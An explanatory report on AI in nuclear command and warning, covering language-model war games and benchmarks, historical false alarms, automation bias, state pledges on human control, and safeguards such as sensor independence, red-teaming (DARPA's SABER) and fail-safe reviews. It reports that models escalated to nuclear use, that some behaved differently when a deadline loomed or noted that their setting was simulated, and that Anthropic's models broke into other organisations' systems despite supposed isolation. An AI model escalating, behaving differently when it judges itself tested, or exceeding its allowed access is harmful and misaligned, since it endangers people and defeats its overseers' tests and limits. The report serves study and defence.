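| Model | Games in which it crossed the threshold for limited nuclear use | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

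In these rates, Payne counts every move at or above a certain level of escalation, including two options that only threaten an attack on cities, so actual nuclear strikes may have been somewhat rarer. The counts also include accidents. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the program escalated a lesser action that the model had chosen, though some of the paper's notes describe all-out war as the model's choice. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

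GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It crossed the nuclear threshold in one of the six games it played without a deadline and in all eight with one. In one of the games with a deadline, which had a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, often threatening stronger action than it took. Gemini cited this record when it predicted a purely conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into all-out war.

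A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have judged GPT-5.2 too passive to be dangerous. But the deadline may not be the only cause of the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In one, the briefing said that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat meant the end of the government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of these differences, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios for the deadline to be the likely explanation. The best support for this is that GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons as a deadline approached in a milder scenario about mining rights. A direct test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

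### A benchmark with 380,000 answers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues reported a much larger study with a simpler design in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026). Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country facing the decision and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then ran each prompt five times on each of eight models. In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

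The models came from American and Chinese developers and included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Newer versions have since replaced at least the GPT, Claude, Gemini and GLM models.

Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests nuclear threats this often could help make them seem normal.

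The models' answers also varied when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs of an escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

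Changing the country being advised had a larger effect than changing the wording. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different forces and policies. In a closely read sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate of nuclear threats or use by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no clear change.

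### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the gap between nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers and in 95% of games arises because one figure counts single answers and the other counts whole games. Games in Payne's simulation averaged about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would contain at least one strike.

The list of options could explain the rest. Four of Payne's 30 options were nuclear strikes, so two players who picked at random would launch at least one in about 99% of games of average length. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of how models reason. The absence of concessions is stronger evidence, because eight of the options were concessions and random players would have made about 175 in the whole tournament, while the models made none.

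Payne suggests that training may make it easier for models to escalate than to give way, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Another possible explanation is that models refused to concede because they were playing to win. Under the rules, territory went to whichever side escalated further, and several briefings warned that backing down would encourage other challengers or drive away allies.

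Comparisons with people are just as hard to interpret. In the human game about hacking, 9% of teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, several times the rate for any model in the benchmark. This difference does not show that people are more dangerous, because those teams faced an invasion and many had secret access to the enemy's command system. A 2024 study gave people and models the same US-China crisis. According to Jensen and colleagues, it found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but the crisis offered no nuclear options. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and its designers want future studies to collect them.

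League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game with AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they conclude that nobody knows why AI players escalate. Training, instructions, scoring and the choice of options could all contribute, and a study that changes several of them at once cannot separate their effects.

### Do the results apply to real crises?

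Researchers cannot assume that a language model would give the same advice in a command post as in a war game, where no lives are at stake. Schelling recalled that human players could become so absorbed that a scenario began to seem real, but it is unclear whether anything comparable happens to a model. Payne suggests that fear may restrain human leaders in a way that models do not share. A model might also act differently if its prompt reads like an exercise, as Anthropic's models did when they stated that their surroundings were simulated.

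A related objection is that the Cold War setting might have led the models to imitate old strategic writing. Payne replies that every model played both sides, and that the three behaved very differently despite identical country profiles. This is good evidence that the setting did not dictate each move, but it could still have made all three models more aggressive than they would otherwise have been.

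No state has said it would let a language model decide on nuclear use. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, have said "in some form" that humans will stay in control. That is a looser standard than the public commitments described earlier, which Russia has not made. Payne agrees with Jensen and colleagues that models should not make this decision, and both defend their work by arguing that models may still shape the assessments and options that leaders see.

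That defence is convincing as a reason to study the models, but the simulations leave out the most important step, which is human review of the model's advice. In Payne's game a model's choice took effect immediately, whereas in a real crisis analysts, officers and advisers could reject its recommendation. None of these language-model studies measured how often people would do so, which would take experiments on automation bias. The results so far show how a model's advice can go wrong, but they don't estimate how much it would raise the risk of nuclear war.

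### Moves that the designers left out

Any game contains only the moves that its rules or players supply. It can reveal a failure, as Payne's deadline games did, but it cannot rule out others.

Free-form play reduces this limit somewhat. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with the lead researcher on its study of thinking machines, describes a good game as one that leads players to new insights. In the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise, some players proposed telling the adversary that their AI systems were still experimental. In the hacking game, players' trust in their secret access surprised the designers, who had described the access and the weakness in nearly identical terms.

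The same game also shows how much a design can steer free play. The designers told the teams without secret access to the rival's NC3 that they had "no access", which raised the idea of hacking it. Nearly a third of these teams wrote a hacking attack into their plans, but the idea may not have been their own. A truly new move creates another difficulty, because an umpire must decide its effect and may know no more about it than the players do.

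Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of prompts with the extra option "None of the above" and asked any model that chose it to propose an alternative. Models did so in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 28 of 72 on other topics. Most of the 40 proposals combined the existing options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one had a nuclear element. Twelve differed clearly from the model's usual answer, and eight of those moved towards restraint or cooperation. The original options had therefore left out some moderate choices, although few of the proposals were new ideas.

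AI could also write the scenarios. The early simulations did this in part. A language model described the state of the world at the end of each day, but the countries still chose from the same 27 actions. The benchmark's thousands of prompts, by contrast, all come from 151 situations that people wrote, with different countries and sentences inserted, so they test the effect of wording much more thoroughly than they test new kinds of crisis.

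A model could easily write thousands of new situations, and some would probably contain combinations that a small group of experts had missed. This would help most if the model overlooked different things than the experts did. If the same model also played the leaders, it might leave out the situations it handled badly, just as the Go program KataGo never learned from self-play to defend against the ring attack.

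None of the studies described here tested whether scenarios written by AI reveal failures that human designers miss. Researchers could test this by hiding flaws in a simulated warning system and comparing how many the AI-written and human-written scenarios expose. But this test would cover only flaws that somebody had thought to hide.

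## Would a human decision-maker catch a failure that nobody foresaw?

The simulations with language models left out the officers and advisers who could reject a bad recommendation. Governments rely heavily on such people, and most nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. People have caught failures that no engineer predicted, but they have also acted on software errors. They are most likely to catch a failure that looks odd, and an opponent can try to make the failure look normal.

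### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on watch in the bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and gave the report its highest reliability rating. Tension was already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. As Horowitz recounts, Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

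He was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the heat of rocket engines, but Petrov did not know that. In later interviews he gave several reasons for his doubt. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He thought the new system still had faults. The staff watching the satellite images saw no missiles, although his instructions were to go by the computer. Still, he thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false, and he was sure only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

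The Petrov incident is the strongest case for human judgment, because Petrov used knowledge that the warning system did not have. Agahi argues that software may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a real threat. Petrov could notice that the reported attack was implausibly small without anyone having foreseen how sunlight on clouds would affect the system.

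One success is weak evidence of how often officers would succeed. Someone who caught only one false alarm in 20 would still have a 5% chance of catching the first. Petrov was also unusual. He had trained as an engineer and believed that his colleagues, who were career soldiers, might have reported an attack. The historical record is also biased toward successes, since a false alarm that fooled everyone could have ended in nuclear war. Moreover, Petrov did not control any missiles, and Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet leaders would probably have waited for radar confirmation before launching.

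Petrov's reasoning would work less well against deliberate deception. An opponent who wanted to provoke a launch could fake hundreds of missiles instead of five. A real attacker could start with a few missiles aimed at command posts, hoping officers would dismiss them as another malfunction.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen on board. In April they shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

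A British military inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. The battery was still waiting for its communications equipment, so the crew knew less about other aircraft in the area. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

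The F/A-18 shooting shows another way for human control to fail. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre writes that commanders had responded to the first shooting by keeping launchers on standby. When a ballistic missile appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so the order led it to fire immediately, although the officer had not intended to authorise firing.

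The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. That made some sense for a heavy missile attack, but Patriot crews engaged only nine Iraqi missiles during the war, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software mistook just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alarms would be friendly aircraft. But the same automation helped crews hit almost all the real missiles, so telling them to distrust it would have risked letting some through.

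### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight using gauges that were always correct. Students without an automated aid caught 97% of the events that needed a response. Students with a usually reliable aid caught only 59% of the events it failed to report. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. A second source of information therefore helps only if people look at it and are willing to act on it.

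The largest test in a military setting is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how they described the adviser's testing and competence, and measured how often people changed their answers.

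People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident people were in themselves and how the adviser was described.

If this pattern holds for officers, a short introductory course on AI might make them more likely to accept its mistakes. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge of AI rather than assigning it at random, so other differences between respondents could explain part of the result. The respondents were also members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey, with nobody's life at stake.

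Trusting a system too little can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack. Under stress from a fight with Iranian boats, they acted on what they expected to see. The policy advisers who distrusted AI in the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise could make the same kind of mistake.

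An opponent can exploit either tendency. In the earlier example of a crisis with a 5% chance of an induced false alarm, only 17% of alarms were genuine. Suppose an officer reviews each alarm and rejects 90% of the false ones but also 10% of the genuine ones. The share of accepted alarms that are genuine rises to 64%. If the opponent learns what makes officers suspicious and designs false alarms that officers reject only 20% of the time, that share falls to 18%, barely higher than with no review, and officers still reject 10% of genuine alarms.

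An opponent preparing a real attack would want officers to reject true alarms. It could provoke minor false alarms in calm periods and leak a convincing report, true or not, that someone had hacked the warning system. If officers started to dismiss half of all alarms, they would ignore half of the real ones, even though the software still worked perfectly.

### What states have promised

In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Shanahan points out that their statement does not mention AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed more narrowly on human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

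Congress adopted a similar principle in the 2025 fiscal year defence act. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. Congress did not pass a stricter 2023 bill, described by Su and colleagues, that would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

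On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Such resolutions are not binding. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the states that voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. France, Britain and the United States therefore opposed a resolution whose central demand was similar to their own promise, though it also asked them to explain publicly how they would keep that promise.

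The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, produced no joint commitment. Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that it was the third in a row to end without consensus. In their reports to the conference, the United States renewed its promise, and Russia wrote that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces and called this approach "an immutable constant". Russia's statement is close to the commitments of the treaty's other four recognised nuclear powers, but Russia didn't specify which decisions it meant.

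Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted their conference (WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

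| Statement | What people are to control | Does it cover the information that leaders receive? |
|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Yes, where an action is "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | The execution of a president's decision | Not expressly |
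| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Only within those systems |
| US report to the treaty conference, 2026 | "Informing and executing" a president's decisions | Yes, with "a human 'in the loop'" |
| Russian report to the same conference, 2026 | Nuclear weapons generally | Unclear |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as reported | Military decisions that use AI | Unclear |

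### What the promises leave undefined

States have not specified which actions are "critical to informing" a nuclear decision. The phrase surely covers an officer's judgment that an attack is under way, but it may not cover a language model's summary of an intercepted message, even if the officer's judgment later depends on that summary.

The phrase "in the loop" is no clearer. The Arms Control Association cites a 2012 Pentagon definition under which a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorise its targets. If the operator can only step in to stop it, the human is "on the loop". These terms describe how a weapon fires, so they give little guidance on what counts as a human in the loop for "informing" a president, and one official reading a machine-written briefing aloud might qualify.

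American policy also sets a lower standard for conventional weapons. SIPRI (2026) notes that it calls for human "judgement" over these weapons instead of human "control". Errors in conventional intelligence and targeting software can affect nuclear decisions, so some of the systems that most need checking may fall under the lower standard. Russia has opposed putting "meaningful human control" into any international agreement, arguing that the term has no clear legal definition.

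Agreement on a definition might be hard to reach for another reason. According to Su and colleagues, the United States dropped a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from its 2023 declaration on military AI while seeking other countries' support. Officials from states without nuclear weapons had worried that the principle could make a human decision to use such weapons seem legitimate.

The promises may not last, either. Su and colleagues quote the commander of Russia's land-based nuclear missiles as saying in 2024 that replacing a human in the launch decision was "currently impractical" because the technology was not ready. A rival also could not easily check whether a state was keeping its promise, as a commentary in War on the Rocks points out.

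### How much control a person would have

Even if every state kept its promise and a person made the final decision, that person might have too little time. In 1983, Petrov waited 23 minutes for the evidence that made him certain, but a president who wanted to launch missiles before they were destroyed might have ten minutes or less. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI had shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation.

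The person might also see only what the software had selected. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as telling Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, including the interpretation of "vast data streams". If software summarised 10,000 intercepted messages an hour and an analyst needed one minute to read each, checking them all would require 167 analysts. Ten analysts could read 6% of them, so if the summary left out a doubt that a source had expressed in one message, they would probably miss it.

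Filtering could also remove the detail that makes a person suspicious. Petrov knew that the system had reported five missiles. A modern display might show only that an attack was 97% likely, and an officer who couldn't see the number of missiles wouldn't notice that it was strangely small.

Several displays may also depend on the same software, so the same error could appear on all of them. An officer who compared them carefully would then be more confident without being any more likely to be right. By contrast, the staff who told Petrov that they saw no missiles were looking at the images themselves.

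People may not notice when these limits turn a decision into a formality. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said in October that AI was entering so many functions that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control", according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

### Refusing without an explanation

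A person can stop a failure from causing a war without understanding it. Petrov and the Patriot crew only had to wait. Petrov could not have explained how sunlight had set off the satellite alarm, and the crew would not have needed to know why the software had misclassified the Tornado. A leader who delays can find out whether an alarm is real, because a real attack would soon produce explosions, which a hacker cannot fake on a screen for long.

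This reply is persuasive for a false alarm about missiles in flight, provided the country can safely wait. A state that hides its missiles well can, but the leader of a state with exposed missiles would be under much more pressure to act on a doubtful warning. Waiting also prevents a mistaken launch only if nothing is launched until someone gives an order. An automated system like Perimeter, or local commanders who already had permission to launch, could remove that protection.

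Officers must also feel free to refuse to act on a warning they doubt. Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook up to date during the alarm. Officers who expect punishment for doubting a machine will pass its warning up the chain, and each of their superiors may assume that someone below has already checked it. Horowitz also raises the concern that a military with complete trust in its software might put fewer officers on watch or remove them from the process altogether.

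Even experienced people may lose the skills they need to doubt a machine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on doctors in Poland who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before AI was introduced. The study was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. Warning officers could face a harder problem, since they have no real attacks to practise on.

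Refusal offers no protection if software hides an attack, because there is no alarm to question. Refusal is also difficult when false beliefs build up over weeks. A leader who has read a hundred slightly distorted summaries may become convinced that a rival is preparing for war, without any single report looking wrong. Waiting another day would bring more summaries from the same source. The leader could call the rival directly. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. But a leader who already expected an attack might take any reassurance as deception.

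## What protects against weaknesses that cannot be listed in advance?

The most dependable safeguards work regardless of what caused the failure. Red-teaming is less dependable because it protects only against the weaknesses that the red team finds. Some safeguards limit what a faulty system can do before anyone notices the fault. Others give officers the time and evidence they need to refuse to act on a doubtful warning, which can stop a failure that no engineer predicted.

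### Limits on what AI can do

A military can limit in advance the harm an AI tool's failure could do, without predicting every way the tool might fail. Suppose a tool receives data from a warning network through hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. A fault or an intruder in the tool then cannot alter the network, even if nobody knows the fault exists.

Having fewer connections between systems helps in a similar way. If ten systems all exchange data, there are 45 links between them, and a failure in one can reach the other nine. Splitting them into two separate groups of five leaves 20 links, and a failure can reach at most four other systems. The drawback is that no software can then combine data from both groups, and combining data is often the reason for buying the software. The missile-threat system that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked for in 2026 would add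 a connection, because it would send its output directly to automated command-and-control software.

AI that defends networks can also give attackers a way in. The US Army's Project Griffin aims to build agents that read data from the Army's network sensors and automatically act against intruders. An Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) warned that vulnerable agents "roaming around" would leave the Army more exposed.

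Limits also tend to erode. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), an account by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) of a roundtable with more than 60 participants, warns of "function creep", in which a tool introduced for a safe task gradually takes on a dangerous one. For example, software that predicts which missiles will break down might start supplying figures for war plans. FAS suggests starting with uses such as maintenance, logistics and finding software flaws, and requiring a new review, new tests and new authorisation before any tool moves to a more sensitive function.

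These measures protect against unforeseen failures only if the limits are actually in place. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems when Anthropic believed they had no internet access. A one-way link also cannot stop an officer from believing a false summary and passing it on.

### Independent evidence

Suppose two sensors each give a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks, and officers act only if both report an attack. If the sensors err independently, they give a false alarm together once in 100 million checks (1/10,000 × 1/10,000). But suppose 1% of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, such as a single AI model that processes both feeds. That cause alone produces a joint false alarm once in a million checks (1/10,000 × 1/100). This is a common-cause failure, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint false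 alarms by a factor of about 100.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False agreement | Average time between false agreements, at one check a minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million checks | 190 years |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 9 million | 17 years |
| 1% | About 1 in a million | 1.9 years |
| 10% | About 1 in 100,000 | 10 weeks |
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 1 week |

A third sensor that fed the same AI model would hardly help, because if the common cause affected all three, they would still agree on a false reading about once in a million checks. Removing the shared model would help far more.

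Engineers can't confirm independence just by watching the system run. To be 95% confident that false agreement happens in fewer than one in 100 million checks, they would need 300 million checks with no false agreement. At one check a minute, that would take about 570 years. They have to design for independence, with sensors that rely on different physics, separate software trained on separate data, and a way for officers to see the original readings. They also have to look for less obvious connections, such as a shared supplier or a software update that reaches both systems on the same night.

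Against an opponent, the calculation depends on how often someone who fools one sensor can also fool the other. In the earlier crisis example, with a 5% chance of an induced false alarm, only 17% of alarms were genuine. If officers required a second sensor to confirm the alarm, and an opponent who had fooled the first could fool the second a fifth of the time, about half of the confirmed alarms would be genuine. If one AI model interpreted both feeds, fooling that model might be enough to produce a confirmed false alarm, and the figure could stay at 17%.

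Requiring two separate sources to agree protects against an unforeseen failure as long as the failure affects only one of them. It also makes a real attack harder to confirm. Two independent sensors that each detect 99% of attacks will both detect only about 98%, and an attacker who destroys one can prevent confirmation. A military could respond to the loss of a sensor by moving its forces and warning its leaders, without treating the loss as permission to launch.

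### More time to decide

Waiting exposes almost any false report of missiles in flight, but it is safe only if enough weapons would survive a real attack. Imagine a country with 400 warheads in silos and 600 on submarines that its rival cannot find. Its warning system reports an attack, and there is a 17% chance that the report is true. If the leader waits, the country can lose no more than the 400 warheads in silos and can still retaliate with the other 600. If the leader launches at once, there is an 83% chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Without the submarines, waiting could leave the country unable to respond.

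The main objection is that planning to wait makes a state's silos a better target. A rival who expected the missiles to stay in the ground might hope to destroy 400 warheads and then face weaker retaliation. The threat of launching on warning removes that hope. Giving up the threat matters little if the 600 warheads at sea are enough to deter the rival's leader.

For a state with secure submarines, giving up some deterrence to avoid a mistaken launch seems worthwhile. Such a state could also keep the ability to launch on warning but plan so that it never has to rely on it. The choice is harder for a state with a few exposed missiles. Uncrewed submarines or aircraft that stay out for months might make its forces more secure, as Horowitz notes, but it would have less control over the weapons they carry.

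The United States has made one such reform, giving up its missile silos, harder. According to FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, every year since fiscal year 2017 Congress has barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles, and the 2026 defence act wrote that minimum into the permanent US Code. The law doesn't require anyone to launch on warning, but a president who wanted to give up the silos would need Congress to change it.

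Software that recognises a launch sooner would leave more time to decide only if commanders did not demand an earlier answer. One speaker at the FAS roundtable argued that delay itself can calm a crisis, because diplomats and officials who have to talk to each other act more slowly and with more restraint.

### Red teams

A red team is useful when it finds a weakness, but its failure to find one proves little. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a warning system has a serious flaw, and a red team would find such a flaw 60% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls from 50% to 29%. After five independent attempts, it falls to 1%. But if the team's methods would reveal the flaw only 5% of the time, five failed attempts reduce the chance only to 44%. The team cannot tell which case it is in, and five attempts by people with the same training are not independent.

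*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that most AI red teaming looks for flaws in individual models and overlooks what happens when models, users and their surroundings interact. Some attacks are also hard for red teams to imitate. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US government lead regular red-team exercises against leading AI companies, but acknowledges that it is unclear how a red team could test for poisoning of the data used in a model's initial training.

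Clean test results also go out of date. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have solved the UK's hardest hacking exercise. A network that withstood the previous year's tools would therefore need testing again.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to make this kind of testing routine through a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The programme's official page, *SABER*, says that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI under controlled conditions, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". SABER aims to build a model red team that can attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones in realistic exercises.

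SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had focused too much on the model. An opponent could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data or the communication links. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), SABER's red team has to consider effects on several sensors at once. That could reveal common-cause failures that a test of one camera would miss.

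The plan begins with four months of preparation. Teams then spend nine months on ground vehicles, with four exercises that alternate between attacks and improvements to the red team's methods. They repeat this with drones, then write up their tactics. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes the exercises as more than "one-off verifications".

SABER does not appear to have published any results yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that the arms company BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop attacks in the physical world, so the work could continue into 2028. Even good results would apply only to vehicles and drones, so nuclear warning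 systems would need their own tests.

### Plans that expect to be wrong

In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued that defence planners should expect their predictions to fail. He thought planning for a wide range of scenarios was good practice but wouldn't prevent surprises. He recommended delaying some decisions until more is known, buying equipment that can adapt to new purposes, building more of it for short-term use, and keeping competing designs. A military that followed this advice would avoid relying on one AI model for 30 years, or on one supplier for every headquarters. But short-lived equipment has to be retested often, which is a serious expense for systems that must meet nuclear standards.

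James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a more specific method, which Dewar described in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). Planners list the assumptions on which a plan depends and pick out those that are both essential and likely to fail. For each one, they choose signs that it is failing, actions that could help keep it true, and preparations in case it proves false.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) names three assumptions behind past nuclear safety reviews that may no longer hold. They are that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central to decisions, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. A military that applied Dewar's method to AI in nuclear warning might write entries like these:

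| Assumption | Sign that it is failing | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Two warning feeds make separate mistakes | Both show the same false missile after a software update | Officers switch to the original sensor readings |
| Officers check what the software reports | They accept most of the errors that trainers plant in exercises | Analysts write their own assessment before seeing the software's |
| The test cases resemble the rival's forces | The software becomes unsure about routine launches | The software stops feeding nuclear warnings until engineers have retested it |

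None of these fallbacks requires anyone to know why the assumption failed, but planners can't monitor an assumption until they notice they are making it. In Anthropic's exercises, a monitor that reported any traffic leaving the supposedly sealed network would have exposed the mistake. To install one, somebody would have had to consider that the network might not be sealed.

An opponent who knew the signs could try to avoid triggering them. The fallback also depends on officers being able to read the original data, and after years of looking at a combined display they may no longer be able to. Similarly, after the Polish doctors began using AI, they found fewer growths when working without it than they had before. Officers would need to practise regularly without the software, including at times they did not choose.

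### Reviews and risk assessments

A nuclear fail-safe review is an independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons, command systems and warning systems that looks for ways to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In the early 1990s, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney asked former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to lead the first American review, and the government later made some of the improvements the review identified, according to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*. Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. That review finished in 2024, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, and Congress received a briefing on it.

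NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to hold such reviews regularly and to design them with AI in mind. Each state can do this without negotiating with a rival. Outside reviewers are likely to notice things that the people who run a system overlook, so a review offers some protection against failures that nobody has listed. But three decades between reviews is far too long for software that changes every few months.

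The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes that the Pentagon assess AI before it enters nuclear systems. Strategic Command, DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the agency that maintains American warheads would write a common procedure covering false statements by AI, people's reliance on it, and attacks on it. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's digital and AI office would then apply the procedure. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements for the American arsenal, so that people who understand AI would be present when officials decide what to buy.

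The procedure would help most with the risks it names and with known attacks. The seat on the council could help more with unforeseen failures, because AI specialists could object to a dangerous connection before anyone built it.

Much of this remains on paper:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent fail-safe review in the United States | Completed in the early 1990s and again in 2024, but not held regularly |
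| Fail-safe reviews in other nuclear-armed states | NTI has held workshops with experts and officials from China, France, the UK, India and Pakistan |
| Fail-safe reviews designed around AI | Proposed |
| Standard risk procedure for AI in nuclear command | Proposed |
| Regular red-teaming of battlefield AI (SABER) | Under way for vehicles and drones |
| Political declaration on responsible military AI | Endorsed by 60 countries, according to Horowitz |
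| Agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems | Proposed |

### Agreements between rivals

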